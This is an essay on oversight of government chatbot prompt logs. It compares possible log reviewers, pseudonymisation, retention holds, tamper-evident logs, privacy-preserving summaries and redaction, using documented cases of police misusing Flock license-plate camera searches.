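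The first argument against reviewing logs is that senior officials, who have the most power to misuse their position, are also the most likely to decide who reads the log and what the filter looks for. A complete record of staff's questions, doubts and drafts would give someone like Braselton's police chief a new way to find the employee who might report him. It could also discourage the questions an agency should most want its staff to ask, such as whether an instruction is legal. Careful wrongdoers would use a phone instead, so the log would fill with honest people's private affairs and citizens' files.

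The argument about victims justifies keeping a full log for longer than the 30 days common at US civilian agencies, but it does not justify letting managers browse it. Most of the serious harms of logging come from people reading or searching the log, although a stored log can also leak, and its existence alone may make staff cautious. An agency could try to avoid those harms by opening the log only after a complaint. That would help the accused employee and the losing bidder who already suspects something, but not the nine business owners. To protect them, someone has to read conversations that nobody has complained about, and the analyst is safe only if that person does not report to her manager.

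## Who should read the logs, and what they should see

George Oppedyk, then the sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, looked up his wife's car several times a day in the weeks after a prosecutor complained about him to the state attorney general, his successor told The Washington Post. Oppedyk said he was checking the system's reliability. The attorney general concluded that he could not prove a crime, and Oppedyk resigned months later without facing charges.

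The police chief in Braselton, Georgia, ran the office that held the log of his searches. In Echols County, Georgia, the sheriff asked the Georgia Bureau of Investigation to look into his deputy's searches. In *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, van Pelt counted 411 searches for one license plate by the chief and 205 for one plate by the deputy. The evidence in the two logs was similar, but the sheriff could act against his deputy, while nobody in Braselton's police department had that power over its chief.

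### Five possible readers

An agency's prompt log would have the same weakness if the head of the office controlled it. Giving control to anyone else also has a drawback, usually that they know less about the office's work.

| Reader | Knowledge of the work | Independence from the official | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | High | Low | May have ordered the misuse |
| Internal audit unit | Fairly high | Moderate | Usually answers to the agency's head |
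| Inspector general or data protection authority | Low at first | High | Often arrives late and has few staff |
| AI supplier | Very low | High, but the agency is its customer | Controls the record it is checking |
| The public | Low, except for the people affected | High | Sees innocent people's information too |

The sheriff's office in Albany County, New York, now relies on line managers to control searches of Flock cameras. After an outside tip, it found that a senior investigator had allegedly made more than 4,000 improper searches, about 3,000 of them for a former girlfriend's vehicle. According to WPDH's *NY Investigator Accused of Abusing Flock Cameras to Track her Ex*, a supervisor must now run each search for deputies and link it to a real incident or case, and internal affairs audits the searches every 30 days. Supervisors are well placed to spot an invented case number, but no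 agency could have them type every chatbot prompt. The licensing analyst's manager may also be the person who gave her the 14 names.

Milwaukee's police department audits its use of Flock license-plate cameras internally every month. Its April 2026 report included 24 "outlier uses", according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse*. Some of the plates belonged to suspects in homicide cases, and one was linked to the abduction of a five-year-old, whom police found safe. Only someone with access to the case files could have cleared those searches. Internal audits also catch misuse by subordinates. One in DeKalb County, Georgia, led to the suspension of eight employees, as Croft reported. But Milwaukee has also charged one of its own internal-affairs detectives over his searches.

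Outside bodies can act against an agency's own leaders. In Kansas, a police chief lost his job after the state body that certifies officers alleged that he had used Flock to track his ex. An outside auditor can also examine the supplier. The Illinois Secretary of State found in August 2025 that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026). Insiders can discover problems too. Berkeley's own police had found outside searches marked "ICE" and "CBP" a month earlier. The auditor's independence matters more when the findings would embarrass whoever ordered the audit.

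An inspector general reading the analyst's conversation would still have to ask her department what the 14 names were. An inspector general's independence can also be fragile. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen federal inspectors general in one night in January 2025.

Checks by suppliers can lead to faster action. In Shively, Kentucky, Flock's audit tool flagged an officer on a Monday, and he was in custody by Tuesday, according to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*. He had allegedly made 2,048 searches for his ex-girlfriend's two vehicles, 241 of them while she had a protection order against him. However, those searches ended in May, apparently months before the tool flagged him.

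A supplier also has a commercial interest in misuse appearing rare. In May 2026 a Flock spokesman said there had been fewer than 15 misuse cases nationwide, but The Washington Post later counted 46 involving Flock's system. Flock can also change what the log contains, as it did in December 2025. A chatbot supplier would have the same conflict of interest, and it would know even less about a city's tenders than Flock knows about police cases.

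Members of the public sometimes know something about a log entry that no other reader does. A woman in Massachusetts who had changed her identity after leaving an abusive police officer entered her plate number on Have I Been Flocked. She found searches by his department from 2024 and 2025, and she knew that no police case explained them. According to Jalopnik's *Woman Changed Her Identity To Escape Abusive Cop Ex-Boyfriend*, the department put him on leave within three hours of her complaint, and the department's investigation confirmed the misuse.

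Strangers reading the same logs have less information for interpreting them. Van Pelt, who created the website, noted that another Braselton officer's record looked more suspicious than the chief's, so anyone relying on the numbers might have accused that officer first.

Internal auditors and an outside office complement each other because the auditors understand the work and the outside office can investigate the agency's head. The outside office can do this only if it has its own copy of the log or a right of access that the head cannot revoke.

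### Limiting what the reader sees

Pseudonymised review lets the internal unit read conversations without learning whose they are. If an inspector general's office held the names, the licensing analyst's case could proceed like this:

1. Software flags her conversation as possible retaliation and replaces her name with a code.
2. An internal auditor reads it and either closes the case or writes down what would settle it, which here is whether a fraud referral lists the 14 businesses.
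3. The inspector general's office, which can see who she is, looks for the referral.
4. If it finds one, it tells the auditor to close the case, and nobody in her agency learns her name.
5. If it finds none, it gives her name to an investigator outside her chain of command, along with its reasons.

The formula that turns employee numbers into codes must include a secret key that only the inspector general's office holds. Without the key, anyone could run a publicly known formula on all 100,000 employee numbers at the model agency and match every code to an employee within seconds. A code should stay the same long enough for an auditor to connect five conversations about one tender, then change, so that no one can build a profile of an employee over several years.

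Auditors should come from a different part of the agency, because a colleague could still recognise the analyst from what she wrote about herself. The software should first show auditors only the passages that triggered the flag and enough of the conversation to understand them.

Under this arrangement, the inspector general's office would need 25 people to make all the enquiries in the earlier calculation, which take about 200 hours of work a day. The internal unit could reduce that workload by handling enquiries that don't require a name, such as whether a suspect requirement appeared in the final tender.

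#### Purposes and searches

The agency also needs a closed list of the kinds of misuse auditors may look for, written before anyone opens the log. It might include favouring a bidder, retaliating against a critic, looking up people without a work reason, and entering barred material. An auditor who comes across a job application or a plan to join a union would have to close the conversation without recording it. The agency's head should not be able to add a category, such as "disloyalty", without someone else's approval.

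A ban on searching by employee or opinion would keep the auditors to that list. They would get a queue of flagged and randomly chosen conversations, with no search box. The ban needs an exception for complaints about a named official, so that the inspector general's office could run a search limited to the dates and conduct in the complaint.

The office could also check for filters that secretly select conversations by opinion. Before the agency changed a filter, the office would run the new version on invented conversations, including a draft whistleblower complaint, criticism of the president and a question about union rights. If the filter flagged them, the office would reject the change.

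#### Retention and holds

Short retention limits the damage if someone steals the log or a later administration wants to misuse it. But victims can be slow to find out. The Massachusetts woman complained on 18 June 2026 about searches made no later than December 2025.

A hold stops the deletion of particular records while a case is open. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) announces a hold for Flock's camera data called "Evidence Mode," which lets detectives preserve plate scans for an active investigation. It also recommends that police delete plate scans after seven days, down from 30, though existing customers keep their current limits unless they choose to change them.

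An agency could delete the text of prompts after, say, six months, but keep a bare record for several years of who used the chatbot, when, and with which files. A complaint, a flag an auditor has not yet closed, or a public-records request would put a hold on the relevant conversations. The hold should cover only those conversations, not the employee's whole history, and it should expire unless the inspector general's office renews it. The agency's head should not be able to lift it. Even with these holds, a victim who first learned of the misuse after seven months would find only the bare record.

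#### Watching the reviewers

The access log, which records each conversation a reviewer opens, is much easier to check than the prompts themselves because every entry should match a flag, a random selection or an approved complaint. A computer can check every entry each night and report any without a match to the inspector general's office.

Someone also has to make sure nobody edits the log afterwards. Van Pelt claims in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* that 3% to 7% of the records in Flock's audit logs change daily between downloads, including their timestamps and supposedly unique identifiers. Flock calls its logs tamper-proof. An agency can avoid this kind of dispute by computing a hash of each day's log, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the agency included the previous day's hash in each calculation and sent the result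 to the inspector general's office, the office could detect any later change to an old entry, but not the absence of an entry that was left out from the start.

### Summaries of groups of conversations

Some systems avoid showing anyone individual conversations. Anthropic's *Clio*, from 2024, was an early example. A language model first notes the main features of each conversation, such as the task, and is instructed to leave out personal details. The software groups conversations with similar features, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), the system then drops groups with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, another model grades each summary's privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means it contains names or other direct identifiers.

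This could show an agency that staff in many offices were asking for help tailoring tenders to a favourite supplier. The agency might then simplify its purchasing rules or improve its training, without investigating anyone.

The Bellingham employee's handful of suspect requests, however, would fall far below a cut-off of 50. Even several offenders could go unnoticed. If the model agency had two bid-rigging conversations every working day and deleted its logs after 30 days, it would never hold more than about 44 of them at once. The software might also group them with thousands of honest conversations about tenders.

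In a small office, even a group summary may identify individuals. If it mentions the purchasing team and the team has three members, their manager can probably guess who wrote the prompts.

#### Formal guarantees

*Clio*'s safeguards can fail because they depend on language models correctly removing or noticing private details. *CLIOPATRA* examines how an attacker could extract private information from the finished summaries. *CanaryBench* (2026) also tests summaries for leaks, using canaries, which are invented secrets that testers plant in data and then look for in a system's output. An agency could do the same by planting conversations about a fictitious employee with a rare illness and searching the summaries for any trace of them.

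Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes. In its basic form, for any two logs that differ by one conversation, and for any possible result,

probability of the result with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same limit applies with the two logs swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, including a conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

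A system can achieve this for a count by adding random noise. With the standard method and ε = 1, the noise changes the count by more than 3 only about 5% of the time. A manager could therefore learn that staff had held about 600 conversations about getting around the purchasing rules. But the manager could not reliably tell one such conversation from none, so the noise that protects an innocent employee's question about her health would also hide a single attempt to rig a tender.

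If the guarantee covers each conversation rather than each person, it gives very little protection to someone who has held 600 conversations. To protect people, the system has to limit how much each of them can contribute, so an official who misused the chatbot 600 times might count no more than one who did so once or twice.

*Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. A language model extracts keywords from them, and the system uses differentially private methods to group the conversations and select common keywords. It then writes summaries from those keywords. Google has since used Urania to study requests to its image generator, Nano Banana. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that a simulated attack on Urania revealed very little and that evaluators preferred its summaries to ones made without the privacy guarantee,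 though these results come from Urania's developers. A name that hundreds of employees mention could still appear as a common keyword, because the guarantee protects each contributor, not the people they write about.

Another Google system goes further and hides the raw conversations from the company's own analysts. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes how the system processes them inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer that even its operator cannot inspect, and releases only differentially private totals.

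An agency that used such a system and kept no other log could not trace a worrying pattern to anyone. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, could trace a suspicious group in *Clio* to the accounts behind it. An agency that wants both privacy and investigations could give managers the summaries and have the inspector general's office keep the log. A worrying summary would justify a new filter or a larger random sample, and the office would release names only at the end.

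### The dispute over public search logs

Until December 2025, a search on Flock's system left a detailed record in the organisation log of the officer's own department and in the network log of any other department whose cameras it covered. If a police chief stalked someone through a neighbouring town's cameras, that town had a copy of the evidence that he didn't control.

Some of the logs on Have I Been Flocked still showed plate numbers because a handful of departments had failed to remove them before release. Through the network logs, their mistakes exposed searches by thousands of other departments. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reported that the website had 2.3 million plates and tens of millions of searches. Straight Arrow News' *Flock threatens website hosting license plate data accidentally leaked by cops* reported that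 the data included details of suspects and crime victims.

The website also exposed a Milwaukee officer who had allegedly misused plate searches by looking up his partner's plate 124 times, according to Straight Arrow News' *Police officer’s arrest highlights private surveillance concerns over Flock cameras*.

Flock complained to the website's hosting companies that the site endangered the public and police officers. On 9 December, Flock executive Colwell (2025) told police customers in *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures* that network logs would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched, vehicle descriptions or written reasons. The logs would still include the searching agency, the date and a search identifier, and would add a field for the type of offence. Colwell said this would "protect active investigations and ensure officer safety".

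The concern about investigations is reasonable, because a suspect could enter his own plate number and learn that detectives were looking for his car. Flock also left the full details in each department's organisation log, so a department can still investigate its own officers.

Van Pelt (2025) objects in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* that victims and other police departments can no longer spot a suspicious officer. He quotes Flock's June 2025 promise that every search and its reason would remain permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras the search covered. He is right on this point, because Flock removed information it had promised to preserve. The loss matters most when the suspect is a chief or sheriff, because the log that still has the names is in his own office.

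Replacing names with codes protects people poorly when readers can compare the log with another copy that has names. Some departments' public web pages had used a fixed code for each officer. After Van Pelt's website identified some of the officers, Flock and the departments replaced the codes with the word "redacted". A state auditor with access to the full network logs could check for repeated searches without publishing names or plates.

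Publication has also had a side effect. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be As Vague As Permissible* reports that a police intelligence centre in the Houston area told officers to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searching. Vague entries protect investigations from outsiders, but they also make the reason field less useful to the department's own auditors.

Flock has not announced that it will restore the missing details. The changes Langley announced in August 2026 strengthen checks inside each department but do not let other departments see the names again. Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* lists plates and officers' names as hidden in network logs and available in organisation logs. It still lists a reason column in the network logs, so Flock may have kept some written reasons, or the column may now contain only standard categories.

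FOX 2 Detroit's *Have you been Flocked?* reported that the website was still running in August 2026, with searches up to 31 July. The site shows an officer's first initial and the first letters of the surname when it has them. A driver can find a recent search by plate only if the officer's department has released its log with the plates visible or someone has made another redaction mistake.

Courts may force agencies to disclose more. On 2 September 2026, a Massachusetts judge ruled that the state police could not withhold audit logs from their own plate-reader system if the plate numbers were redacted, according to ACLU of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts Court Rules State Police Must Disclose License Plate Reader Locations* (2026). Researchers could use those logs to study when and why officers search. But unless the police replace each plate number with a consistent code, outsiders won't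 be able to tell whether an officer searched for the same car 400 times.

### Why publishing prompts is harder

A published record of a license plate search can reveal an investigation or identify a victim, but most of its sensitive details are in known columns. In a prompt log, private details about staff and citizens can appear anywhere in the text or in an attached file.

Even search logs become hard to redact when they contain free text. Van Pelt found an entry in which someone had pasted a whole police record about a fatal hit-and-run, including the defendant's name and date of birth, into the case-number field. The Morning Bun (2026) reported that police in Alameda, California, blacked out officers' names in an audit memo, but readers could still copy the text underneath. The city corrected the file after it had become public.

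Removing a column from a spreadsheet takes a moment, but someone has to read a conversation to find everything private in it. At five minutes each, redacting the 1,974 sessions from Kingsland's city manager would take about 165 hours, or four working weeks. One day's conversations at the model agency would take more than 83,000 hours. Software could do a first pass at low cost, but it would miss some private information. Flock has advised police departments to consider whether they can charge an upfront fee for redacting search logs, and a fee for prompt logs could make those logs unaffordable for most residents and small newsrooms.

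Redaction can also remove the evidence. Without the 14 names, a reader would see only that an analyst had compared a hidden list with a hidden file. The Bellingham messages were still revealing because the important names were those of companies bidding for a public contract, and the city had no need to hide them.

An agency could instead publish how many conversations its reviewers opened and for what purposes, how many names the inspector general's office released, and how those cases ended. Outsiders could then see whether the reviews were taking place. The nine business owners would still need someone to tell them that their names had been on a list.
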